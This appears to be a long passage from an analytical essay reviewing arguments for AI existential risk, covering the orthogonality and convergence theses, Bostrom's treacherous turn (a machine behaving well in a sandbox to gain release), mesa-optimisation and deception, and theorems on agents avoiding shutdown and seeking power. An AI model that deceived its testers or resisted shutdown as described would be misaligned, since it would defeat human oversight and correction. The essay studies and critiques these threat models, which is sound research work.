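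Aaronson's main argument against the practical version is that, if it were true, education would make people better at achieving their goals without improving those goals, and we should want anybody who does not share our values to stay ignorant. Aaronson believes that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and cites the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He also calls the Second World War a "civilization-scale test" of orthogonality. He says that most academics who supported the Nazis were second-rate, with exceptions such as Werner Heisenberg, and that the Allies won partly because their better cause attracted cleverer people.

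The evidence from the war is weak. The Nazis drove out Jewish scientists regardless of their views, so moral judgement alone did not determine which side scientists worked for. The argument from education is better, but schools and universities deliberately teach values along with skills, and their students already have human social instincts. A link between learning and decency in people is therefore good evidence that the two are not independent in people. How far this applies to machines depends on how much they resemble us or learn from us.

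Aaronson expected the objection that comparisons with humans don't apply to AI. He answered that ChatGPT has no single obvious goal, and that future AIs might also have partial or changeable goals rather than relentlessly maximising one. Defenders of orthogonality have replied that he misread the thesis, which is compatible with a model picking up human attitudes from human text. But he had said explicitly that he was disputing the practical version of the thesis, and he had conceded the other. He estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, but did not claim to derive this figure from his view of orthogonality.

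Heylighen makes a similar but more detailed argument about large language models. These models learn from human writing, in which people usually condemn murder and theft, so they absorb values along with facts. This is evidence against independence in these systems, though how reliably training favours good goals is a separate question. Heylighen also argues that separating goals from intelligence would cripple any agent. A machine that judged every option only by how many paperclips it produced would face more possible plans and obstacles than any computer could examine. People and language models cope because their many values direct them towards what is relevant.

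If this were correct, it would threaten even the possibility claim. But knowing which considerations are relevant to a plan is different from wanting the plan to succeed. A paperclip maker could use a learned sense of what usually works to narrow its options to a handful, as a human factory manager does, and then pick the one that yields the most paperclips.

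## Superintelligence and the claim that disaster is the default

People who get from orthogonality to danger in a sentence or two are often shortening a longer argument, the best-known version of which is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In one chapter, he restates the two theses much as they appeared in his 2012 paper. In the next, "Is the default outcome doom?", he combines them with a claim about power and concludes that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the extinction of the intelligent life that began on Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

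### The argument and its hedges

Bostrom starts from his earlier argument that the first superintelligence might well gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it shape the future as it preferred. It could then become what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals, and what happened next would depend on its final goals.

His discussion of those goals mostly repeats the 2012 paper, with two changes. In the paper, he wrote that a superintelligence that valued only the digits of pi was "probably technically easier" to build than one that valued human welfare, which becomes "technically a lot easier" in the book. Bostrom also now infers from this that, unless somebody makes a special effort, the first superintelligence "may have some such random or reductionistic final goal".

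Bostrom then uses the convergence thesis to argue, as in the paper, that a machine with such a goal would often have reason to gather resources without limit and remove threats. Humans might be threats, and they are certainly resources, since the machine could use their atoms for something else. They also need many more resources to stay alive. Bostrom concludes that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct".

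Bostrom hedges each step of his argument. The first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have inhuman goals and "would likely" have reasons to acquire resources. A reader could take these phrases to mean 30%, 40% and 70%, with each figure assuming that the earlier steps hold, which gives about an 8% chance that all three hold. A more pessimistic reader could take them to mean 80%, 90% and 95%, which gives 68%. Both readings are consistent with Bostrom's wording. Both also leave out the gap between having a reason to acquire resources and acquiring them on a scale that kills everyone, though that gap is small for a singleton with one simple goal.

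The word "default" makes the claim conditional, much as "unless explicitly counteracted" did for Omohundro's, so the chance of an actual disaster depends on what precautions people take and how well they work. Bostrom acknowledges that his argument leaves some points unresolved, since a project might stop its machine from gaining a decisive advantage, or might give it final goals that leave room for a satisfactory range of human values.

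Even a careful summary can easily lose the hedges in Bostrom's book. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), the philosopher Gregor Betz mapped which of Bostrom's claims support which. He kept "plausible default outcome" as the headline but stated the supporting claims more strongly than Bostrom had.

| Step | Bostrom's chapter | Betz's map |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The first superintelligence "may shape the future" | It "has the cognitive and physical means" to control any resources on Earth |
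| Goals | It "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals" | Cognitive abilities are "largely independent from" final goals |
| Resources | It "would likely have instrumental reasons" to acquire them without limit | All superintelligent systems "are likely to share" the aim of acquiring as many as possible |
| Outcome | It "could easily" be rapid extinction | The system "is likely to bring under control all resources on Earth" |

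Anyone who accepted the claims in the right-hand column would have good reason to expect extinction, while accepting those in the middle column would be good reason to worry about it.

### Why the first superintelligence might have a bad goal

The whole argument depends on the machine's goals. A machine that only calculates the digits of pi may be easier to build than one with human values, but this is no better evidence of what those goals will be than it was in 2012, because a company that wants a useful machine has little reason to give it that goal.

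Bostrom has a better argument, that carefully chosen goals could also lead to disaster. In what he calls perverse instantiation, the machine satisfies its goal in a way its programmers never intended. Told to make us smile, it paralyses our faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to touch facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Told to make us happy, it puts electrodes in our pleasure centres, or copies our minds into computers and replays one minute of drugged bliss for ever. Bostrom thinks we should worry even when we can't see how a goal would go wrong, because a superintelligence is better at finding loopholes than we are.

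Bostrom anticipates the reply that a superintelligence would know what we meant. He says it may well know, but its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine that understands us is bound to obey us. But it assumes that programmers give the machine its goal as a sentence, which it then follows literally. Whether anyone would build a superintelligence that way is an engineering question.

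In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the same chapter, Bostrom (2014) tells a story in which an obvious safeguard fails. The safeguard is to test the machine in a sandbox, a closed environment, and release it only if it behaves well. Over some decades, AI comes to drive trucks and fly military drones. A truck crashes, a drone fires on civilians, and investigators blame errors of judgement. Smarter systems make fewer such errors, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Then a research team tests a far more general system, grows more confident in it as it becomes more intelligent, and releases it.

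In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, a machine cooperates while it is weak and strikes once nobody can stop it. An unfriendly machine that plans well enough will see that good behaviour gets it released, so it will act in the sandbox just as a friendly one would. Later writers use "scheming" for a version of this in which an AI behaves well in training to gain power for its own ends afterwards.

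Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that their machine is unfriendly. If friendly and unfriendly machines always pass a test, passing it leaves the estimate at 10%. If friendly machines always pass but unfriendly ones fail half the time, one pass lowers the estimate to about 5%, and passing five independent tests lowers it to about 0.3%. The treacherous turn is a reason to think that testing may be closer to the first case, but it does not bear on the initial 10% estimate.

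An early blog review of the book pointed out that if an AI can always be biding its time, no amount of good behaviour could prove it safe, and for all anyone knows a dangerous AI already exists. The reviewer expected Bostrom to answer that a great deal of reassuring evidence should at least lower the probability of danger, but did not find that answer in the chapter.

### Garfinkel's objections

The most thorough early critique came from Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, who had entered the field after reading *Superintelligence* and finding it convincing. In 2020 he examined what he called the classic arguments, Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, in a long podcast interview published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

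Garfinkel rejects the complaint that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be too clever to fill it with paperclips. He says orthogonality is the right answer to it, since someone could in principle design a system that pursues a bizarre goal very effectively. (He also explains "orthogonal" as meaning "basically completely independent", the reading that Sasha objected to.) But he rejects a picture of AI development that often accompanies orthogonality, in which machines get steadily smarter while a separate group of people tries to work out which goals to give them, and disaster follows if the goals aren't ready by the time superintelligence arrives.

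His objection is that engineers create goals and abilities together. A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that expands with heat and cuts off the current at a certain temperature. The strip makes the device act as if it were trying to keep the room's temperature steady, and also makes it succeed. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer, wrote rules and search procedures that made it both act as if it wanted to win and good at winning. A system that learns from rewards starts out behaving more or less at random, and develops something like a goal as it gains skill. Evolution also did not give us one set of genes for intelligence and another for what to do with it.

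Garfinkel's main example is a robot that cleans houses. An engineer who rewards it for removing dust will get a robot that throws out dusty valuables and rips open the sofa cushions. Adding a rule about which objects to keep doesn't help much, because nobody can write in code everything that makes an object worth keeping. The engineer needs subtler methods, such as having the robot learn from people's reactions or from watching someone clean. AI safety researchers develop methods of this kind, and until the methods work there is no cleaning robot that anyone would buy. On Garfinkel's account, then, engineers would not have a superintelligent cleaner before they had worked out how to give it the right goal.

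This point counts against Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence with a simple goal would be easier to build. Although the goal of calculating pi is easy to write down, an engineer who rewarded a system for each correct digit would probably end up with a good pi program, which would not be able to outwit anyone. The broad abilities that make a superintelligence dangerous would have to come from training on broad and difficult tasks, and that training also shapes goals.

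Thermostats and chess computers are easy cases for this view, since each does only one thing. Howie Lempel, the interviewer, asked whether it would hold for a much more general machine. Garfinkel replied that generality comes in degrees. You could add shopping to the robot's duties, then email, then planning military invasions, and he saw no point at which its goals and abilities would start to develop separately. Language models fit his account less well than robots do. Developers first train them to predict text, which gives them much of their knowledge, and only then train them to act as helpful assistants. Still, the second stage, which trains them how to behave, turns a text predictor into something people want to use.

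Garfinkel separately objects to how the convergence thesis is used. He finds roughly this argument implicit in the classic writings: most goals lead a system to do appalling things if it pursues them effectively enough; people will build systems that pursue goals effectively; so there is a good chance that people will build systems that do appalling things. This is a counting argument, which treats an outcome as likely because most of the possibilities lead to it.

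Garfinkel answers that to predict what a technology will be like, you have to look at the process that produces it and ask whether that process favours benign designs, rather than count the possible designs. An aeroplane with ten windows, each open or shut, has 1,024 possible arrangements, and only one has every window shut, so someone who forecast by counting arrangements would be 99.9% sure of an open window. Most possible buildings likewise have a hole in the floor somewhere, and most possible preferences about the matter in a room would involve tearing the furniture apart, though hardly anyone has such preferences.

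For AI he thought it probably did. He expected progress to be gradual, so that developers would see harmful tendencies early, in weak systems. Because goals and abilities develop together, he didn't expect anybody to produce a highly capable dust remover by accident. He also noted that engineers train neural networks through many small changes to their internal settings, which seldom produce a wildly different system one change at a time, though he said he was no expert on this.

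The aeroplane example defeats any argument that treats every possible goal as equally likely. It doesn't refute the claim that a very powerful system with a narrow, open-ended goal would have reason to take resources that people need. Garfinkel doesn't deny that claim, but he asks why anyone should expect such a system, and counting possible goals doesn't provide a reason.

### Noticing in time

Most of Garfinkel's optimism depends on people seeing trouble before it becomes serious, so he discussed ways they might miss it. One was mesa-optimisation, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, had recently described. Training might give a system goals of its own that produce the right behaviour in training and the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception and die for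 causes. Later researchers call the competent pursuit of such a goal in new situations goal misgeneralisation.

Garfinkel said in 2020 that AI systems mostly just failed in unfamiliar situations. A self-driving car trained on good roads might skid off an icy one through incompetence, not because of a hidden plan. He found the arguments for mesa-optimisation suggestive but sketchy. He thought a chimpanzee would want food and sex rather than to spread its genes because it can't understand what genes are. But a more sophisticated system might understand the goal its trainers intended, and enough training in varied conditions might then lead it to adopt that goal.

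Training and testing could both miss the difference if the system hides it, a possibility Garfinkel discussed as the treacherous turn. He replied that before anyone builds a machine that can deceive the whole world, people will have built many that try to deceive and do it badly. He mentioned a robot gripper that had pretended to hold an object, and compared early systems to children, who lie constantly and often get caught. If each of 100 deceptive systems independently has a 90% chance of escaping detection, the probability that all of them escape is 0.9^100, or less than one in 30,000.

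This works if capabilities grow gradually and many people have similar systems, and Garfinkel said it weakens as progress becomes more sudden. It also requires people to draw the right lesson from what they catch. In Bostrom's story, investigators study the truck crash and the drone strike but reach a conclusion that is true of weak systems and false of strong ones. Garfinkel could answer that crashes are the wrong kind of warning, and that people who had caught thousands of machines lying would not be so relaxed. The disagreement is then about whether weak systems would show the same fault as strong ones, and neither the story nor the arithmetic can settle that.

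He also pointed out that the treacherous turn explains why we might fail to detect a machine that wants to destroy the world, but not how we would come to have one.

By the end of the interview Garfinkel put the likelihood of an existential disaster from AI safety failures at roughly a tenth of what he had once thought. He likened reading the classic arguments to reading a mathematical proof and finding a doubtful assumption and a few missing steps, which leaves the theorem unproved but possibly true. He still thought AI safety was among the best things to work on, for a much simpler reason: AI systems already misbehave, future ones will be far more powerful, and the damage may grow with their power.

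### The replies

Garfinkel gave the best reply to his own claim that engineers build goals and abilities together. Borrowing an example from Paul Christiano, he imagined an AI that plans cities. As with the cleaning robot, nobody would use it until alignment methods were good enough for it to behave roughly like a human planner. But the faults in a city plan are harder to see than a shredded sofa, and some take decades to appear. So there might be an "unhappy valley", in which alignment is good enough for people to deploy the system but too poor for it to be safe.

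This answers the objection, because engineers who shape goals by checking behaviour can be confident only about the behaviour they can check. A system that had to please its makers in order to exist could still have goals that differ from theirs in situations they didn't check. The argument for danger then rests on a premise about likelihood, that for important tasks it is much easier for a system to seem good than to be good. This premise is about evaluation and commercial pressure, which neither thesis covers. It doesn't imply extinction by itself, since a city planner with slightly wrong goals builds slightly wrong cities. Instrumental convergence becomes relevant if the planner is so powerful and single-minded that even a small difference in goals gives it reason to keep people from correcting it.

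Garfinkel also allowed that the deadline might return in another form, based again on a prediction about how people would behave. No sensible developer would keep training a machine that was becoming ruthless about removing dust, but someone who wanted to cause destruction might.

A presenter at an online reading group on AI safety disputed Garfinkel's criticisms in two recorded talks. According to his summary, several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's published debate with the economist Robin Hanson about the speed of AI progress. He also complained, fairly, that it is hard to analyse texts closely in a conversation.

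Bostrom's chapter on doom does not make the counting argument, which infers from "most goals are dangerous" that the machine's goal will probably be dangerous. Garfinkel called the argument implicit, and the passages he quoted for it came from Yudkowsky's essays and a talk by a colleague at Yudkowsky's institute. Bostrom's book also only partly matches what Garfinkel called the "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI has little effect on the world until a single humanlike system suddenly appears. In the book, the treacherous turn comes after decades of spreading automation. But Bostrom does spend pages on commands that a machine takes literally, and he claims that a superintelligence with a pointless goal would be easier to build. Garfinkel's remarks about literal commands and about building goals and abilities together still apply to those passages, even though the book lacks other arguments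 he criticised.

Garfinkel couldn't think of a realistic way to build a machine that follows instructions as literally as a genie in a fable. If engineers trained a system to carry out requests in English, they would use examples of people responding sensibly, or reward the system when its response pleased the person who asked. Either way, he argued, the system would learn the ordinary meaning of a request.

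Another reader argued in an online exchange with Garfinkel that the classic arguments were incomplete rather than mistaken. The reader held that every argument for AI risk needs orthogonality, convergence and eventual rapid progress as premises, and that the early writers' only error was to treat a rough first picture as complete. The reader thought the arguments still needed grounds for believing that orthogonality applies to the methods people actually use to build AI, and specific reasons to expect the kinds of goals that lead to dangerous instrumental goals. Garfinkel agreed that neither orthogonality nor convergence was false, but he thought they fell far short of establishing a high level of risk and that many presentations had treated them as nearly enough. He did not agree about speed, because the claim that progress would be sudden and localised might turn out to be wrong.

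Anyone who makes this defence concedes the objection, because the missing items are the ones that would make disaster likely. But the defence is a fair account of the history, and it explains why people who accept Garfinkel's criticisms can still cite both theses. "Every argument" is too broad, since someone who fears that a dictator will use an obedient AI to hold power forever needs neither thesis. Even the fear of a misaligned machine requires only that the systems people build could be both very capable and wrongly motivated, which is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's about almost any goal.

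### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven, reduce the standard argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon accept each premise under the right interpretation, but they argue that the right interpretations differ, so the conclusion does not follow.

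Müller and Cannon argue that the case for disaster as the default uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape our control assumes general intelligence, a greater degree of what humans have, which includes the ability to think about one's own goals and change them. Orthogonality assumes instrumental intelligence, which is skill in finding means to a fixed goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the meaning shifts between premises, and they argue that keeping to one meaning doesn't help. If intelligence is general, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and drop it. If it is only instrumental, we have reason to doubt that a superintelligence would escape our control. AlphaZero plays superhuman chess but threatens nobody, because it represents nothing beyond the board.

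The best answer is that their "general intelligence" combines competence across nearly every kind of problem with a readiness to revise one's final goals after thinking about them. Breadth is what makes a machine hard to control. AlphaZero is harmless because it is narrow, but a system that could plan equally well about chess, money, computer security and people could be dangerous whether or not it ever questioned its purpose. Both premises can therefore use "intelligence" to mean broad skill at finding means to ends. They can then be true together, and the argument is valid as a case for taking the danger seriously.

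Müller and Cannon doubt that such a combination is stable, because a mind that understood people would have to understand ethical reflection too. But an agent can understand a consideration and remain unmoved by it. One reader of the paper illustrated this with a thought experiment. Suppose you were certain that everyone you love was in a secret prison, that the people around you were unfeeling simulations, and that the prisoners would go free only if White won a particular game of Go. You would bribe Black's player, guard your own life and seek influence over anybody who might help. Appeals to fair play would not move you, though you would be as intelligent and reflective as you are now. A machine that cared only about Go would be in the same position without the strange beliefs.

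The thought experiment defends a possibility claim, so it answers the charge of invalidity. Müller and Cannon's observation still has some force as a point about likelihood. People sometimes revise their goals after reflection, and if advanced machines did so too, their initial programming would be a poorer guide to their eventual goals. Petersen (2016) had already used a similar idea against Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence as superethical*. Petersen argues that a goal as complicated as human welfare is too hard to program in directly, so a machine would have to learn it, which would in effect require it to reason about what its own goals should be. Petersen thinks this reasoning could be ethical in character.

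His argument doesn't apply to the pi calculator, whose goal is simple enough to need no learning. For machines with learned goals, it gives some reason to hope that reflection would improve them, but no guarantee. Another reader of Müller and Cannon's paper pointed out that a machine might reflect on its goals and conclude that humans, who had put it to work without asking, were its oppressors.

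## The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

Garfinkel thought that counting possible designs was a poor way to predict which ones people would build. By then other researchers had begun to do the counting mathematically. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in many simplified worlds an ideal planner would avoid shutdown under most of the goals it could have. A revised version appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

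Some critics had dismissed worries about power-seeking machines as a projection of human urges onto software. Turner and colleagues asked whether a tendency to seek power could arise without those urges, from the structure of the choices an agent faces.

### States, rewards and power

The worlds in the paper are Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Each world has a finite number of states. In Pac-Man, for example, a state is everything on the screen at one moment. In each state the agent can take certain actions, and each action leads to another state, sometimes with an element of chance.

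A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is to be there, so it serves as the agent's final goal. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate, γ, sets how much the agent cares about the future. At γ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead, and at γ = 1 it cares only about its average reward over an endless future.

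Shutdown is a state that the agent can enter but never leave. The agent keeps receiving that state's reward forever, whatever that reward is, so shutdown is just one possible end state.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they take a probability distribution over reward functions, work out the most an ideal agent starting there could collect under each one, and average the results:

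POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total reward the agent can achieve from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can settle in either of two states, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. A third option would raise the power to 3/4.

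Power in this sense means having options, which money provides and handcuffs take away. It is not defined in terms of power over other people.

### What "most reward functions" means

These figures depend on the distribution. If the only reward function considered gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state has the most power. To say that shutdown offers less power without choosing a particular distribution, Turner and colleagues group each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every such group, it is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the alternative is. Under a further condition, it is optimal for strictly more.

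An agent can shut down or move on, and if it moves on, it can settle in state A or state B. The rewards for these three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent is patient, so it goes wherever the 10 is. There are six ways to assign the rewards.

| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Move on to A |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Move on to A |
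| 5 | 0 | 10 | Move on to B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Move on to B |

Moving on is best in four of the six orderings. The general proof uses the same idea as the table. Swapping shutdown's reward with A's or B's turns any ordering in which shutdown is best into one in which moving on is best, and no two swaps produce the same ordering. So moving on is best in at least twice as many orderings as shutdown is.

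If an agent can either shut down or settle in one of *n* other states, shutdown has the highest reward in one out of every *n* + 1 orderings of the rewards, so moving on is best in the other *n*. With 99 other states, moving on is best in 99% of orderings. In Pac-Man, turning towards a nearby ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while other directions keep thousands of endings within reach. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

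The theorem covers much messier worlds than these, but it requires that the options open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open after the other, once the states have been relabelled. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can break this match. If the ghosts moved at random, an early death would still lead to one particular final screen, but no way of playing on would be certain to lead to any particular screen. The theorem then wouldn't apply, even though the player would have just as much reason to avoid the ghosts.

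Even within the model, optimal agents do not always go to the state with the most power. In one small world in the paper's appendix, one path leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second path is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because going through the state with more power would be a detour.

### What the count leaves out

The count weights every ordering equally. In a footnote, Turner and colleagues point out that designers may be more likely to specify some orderings than others. In the discussion, they write that without prior information we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking in these worlds, but that we do have prior information, because designers "usually try to specify a good reward function".

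Garfinkel's example of an aeroplane with all its windows shut shows how far a designer's intentions can outweigh such a count. Turner and colleagues can fairly reply that most jobs are harder to specify than shut windows, and they suggest that it may be hard to find a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. But that is a claim about engineering, which the theorem doesn't support.

They also say that learned systems are rarely optimal, even when superhuman, and that many real tasks hide part of the world from the agent, which their model does not allow. They expect the main conclusions to carry over because reinforcement learning researchers are always trying to bring their systems closer to the optimum. But a system might approach the optimum on its training tasks and still lack a plan for resisting shutdown.

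The theorem does not show that seeking power harms others. Pac-Man, for example, harms nobody by staying alive. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they do not prove it, and they say they do not yet understand when power-seeking in their sense takes power from others. Thorstad observes that their definition is equally compatible with an agent that wants to be in the best position to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

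He adds that avoiding shutdown belongs to a later stage of the argument for catastrophe. It would explain why people might fail to stop a machine that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the machine was trying to do so. This is the difference between finding something useful and pursuing it no matter what, and the theorem deals only with usefulness.

### How later writers cite it

Turner and colleagues state that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power, but their title is easier to remember than this caveat. In the paper, "tend to" means that an action is optimal for most reward functions, whereas in ordinary English it describes how often agents do something.

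When Turner, then a graduate student, discussed the work on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, the host presented it as a way to evaluate how likely stories about power-seeking AI are. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, goes further and reports "formal proofs that the instrumental convergence thesis holds for various kinds of AI systems". Hadshar then quotes the 2021 paper accurately, including the phrase "most reward functions" and the restriction to Markov decision processes, and concludes that the theoretical case for power-seeking in capable, goal-directed systems is relatively strong.

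The proofs concern the half of Bostrom's thesis about usefulness. They establish the other half, about what agents are likely to pursue, only if the agents are optimal and their goals are a fair sample of the permutations. "Various kinds of AI systems" also suggests systems that people have built, whereas the 2021 proof is about perfect planners in finite worlds. Hadshar's review is more cautious overall than this passage. It rates the evidence for existential risk from misaligned power-seeking as concerning but inconclusive, and finds the empirical evidence of power-seeking at that time weak.

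Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, writes that power-seeking is "not a hypothesis about future superintelligences" because researchers have "proven or measured" it. The rest of the sentence lists the settings where they have done so, which are optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under certain assumptions about training, and small simulated worlds. Clark also warns that the theorem covers most reward functions, not all, and says it is an open question whether today's most advanced systems treat shutdown as a cost. Readers who reach these qualifications will not be misled, but the opening words alone present a result about reward functions as a settled fact about AI.

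### Dreamland

Thorstad had already criticised results of this kind in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), before his 2026 paper distinguished between something being useful and an agent pursuing it. In the 2026 paper, he asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with many, forming a region he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely between its states but can never leave, and nothing happens there except harmless internal activity such as counting sheep.

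Suppose that Dreamland has ten states and the world outside has the same two as before, A and B. With twelve distinct rewards, the highest is in Dreamland in 10 of every 12 orderings. By the same reasoning that showed most agents avoiding shutdown, most would now choose to spend forever in Dreamland.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two options. They can accept the result, in which case we can easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and telling the machines about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see all the dream states as much the same and so value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but says that anyone who gives it has abandoned the method of counting states. If ten dream states should count as one, we can infer little about whether an agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single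 state.

The second answer is better, but it applies to both sides. An agent that doesn't care which sheep it counts gives all ten dream states the same reward, so they count as a single option, and we are back to four orderings in six. But a robot whose only goal is to deliver a parcel also reduces the thousands of ways the world might look afterwards to two options, parcel delivered and parcel not delivered. The number of options on each side depends on which differences matter to the agent, so we need to know something about its goals before we can count them.

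A defender of the theorem could argue that many more goals depend on differences between events in the outside world than on differences between dreams. This is plausible, since people build machines to affect the outside world. But it is an assumption about what machines are likely to care about, and it does not depend on the number of states.

### What permuted values say about one agent

Thorstad also doubts that the count shows much about any particular agent, even when everyone agrees on the states. An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He suggests that the most natural way to make the rearrangements relevant is to treat them as values the agent could easily have had. An agent content to shut down might then seem lucky, because slightly different training could have given it one of the many orderings that favour staying on. If so, we should expect many agents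 trained in roughly the same way to resist shutdown.

Thorstad replies with an example about himself. When he meets an old lady at a crossing, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible. Thorstad doesn't believe he could easily have become that man, even with different parents and a different upbringing. Giving him the options to blackmail or murder her as well doesn't put her in more danger, even though it raises the share of orderings that favour a crime from a half to three quarters (18 of 24).

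Upbringing and training push towards some values and away from others, and Turner and colleagues' model includes neither, which is a good reason not to treat all the permutations as equally likely. Thorstad's positive claim is less convincing. He says that a superintelligence with imperfect moral learning and imperfect training data could still reliably conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. It might well conclude this and disempower humanity anyway, just as Bostrom's happiness machine may know what its programmers meant and not care. Thorstad's own upbringing also covered robbery and the treatment of old ladies, whereas a machine might face choices unlike anything in its training.

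### Retargetable decision-makers

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli tried to drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on some setting, such as a reward function. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting leads it to choose from the first set, some rearrangement of that setting leads it to choose from the second.

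Many procedures that are far from optimal qualify. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a procedure reads a setting from one to six and lets Pac-Man die only if the setting is one, so he survives on five of the six settings. A procedure that makes him walk into the ghost on every setting does not qualify. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if *n* different rearrangements always work, and no two of them produce the same result, then the settings that lead to the second set outnumber those that lead to the first by at least *n* to one.

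Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose the reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so a planner that picks the best one will leave the room under most reward functions. Real learning algorithms differ in how far they can explore. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room under any of the item-based rewards they consider. An algorithm that can explore the neighbouring rooms will stay in the first one only if the key there is worth more than a sword found further on, and swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword.

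Turner and Tadepalli infer that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. They speculate that once training becomes advanced enough, "the trained agents will tend to seek power over the world". They also write that their results don't prove that people will build such agents, and are no cause for concern if the AI shares human interests or can't be retargeted.

They list one more exception, for systems that can be retargeted over actions but not over final outcomes. Suppose the player in the first room will die unless it climbs down a ladder, which is one of five possible first moves. A procedure that ranks the moves will choose one of the other four under most settings, and die. A procedure that ranks the endings will climb down under most reward functions, because survival leaves more endings open. So under the same theorem, death is the more common result in one case and survival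 in the other, depending on whether the procedure ranks moves or endings. Turner and Tadepalli think procedures that rank endings are more useful in practice and more worrying. That judgement is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

Dropping the assumption of optimality removes one objection to the 2021 result. The other objection, that the result counts every setting equally, remains. Counting the possible settings doesn't show which one will be chosen. A taxi, for example, can drive to any address in a city, and only one of those addresses is its garage. It still returns there at the end of every shift, because the driver chooses the destination.

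### Goals that fit the training

Developers cannot specify exactly what a neural network learns. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), researchers at DeepMind, address this problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They begin by granting that the earlier theorems do not immediately imply anything about trained agents, because an agent may not learn to pursue its training reward at all, and training shapes its goals to reflect what people want.

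They define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour was equally consistent with "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When testers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, a case of goal misgeneralisation.

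Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that the agent enters a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. One available action is to shut down. Because the agent has never visited any of the states ahead of it, rearranging their rewards doesn't change how it should have behaved in training. Every rearrangement therefore belongs to the training-compatible set, and the swapping argument from the earlier papers applies within that set.

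In their version, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect rewards repeatedly from any state it can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough and there are *n* such states, avoiding shutdown is best for at least *n* out of *n* + 1 of the compatible goals.

This is a partial answer to Thorstad's story about the old lady. It applies the count only to what happens after training, since training itself settles what happens before then. But to conclude from the count that the agent is "likely" to avoid shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. They call this a simplifying assumption and ask for research on whether it holds, as well as on whether the agent learns a goal at all and whether the new situation is cut off from everything in its training.

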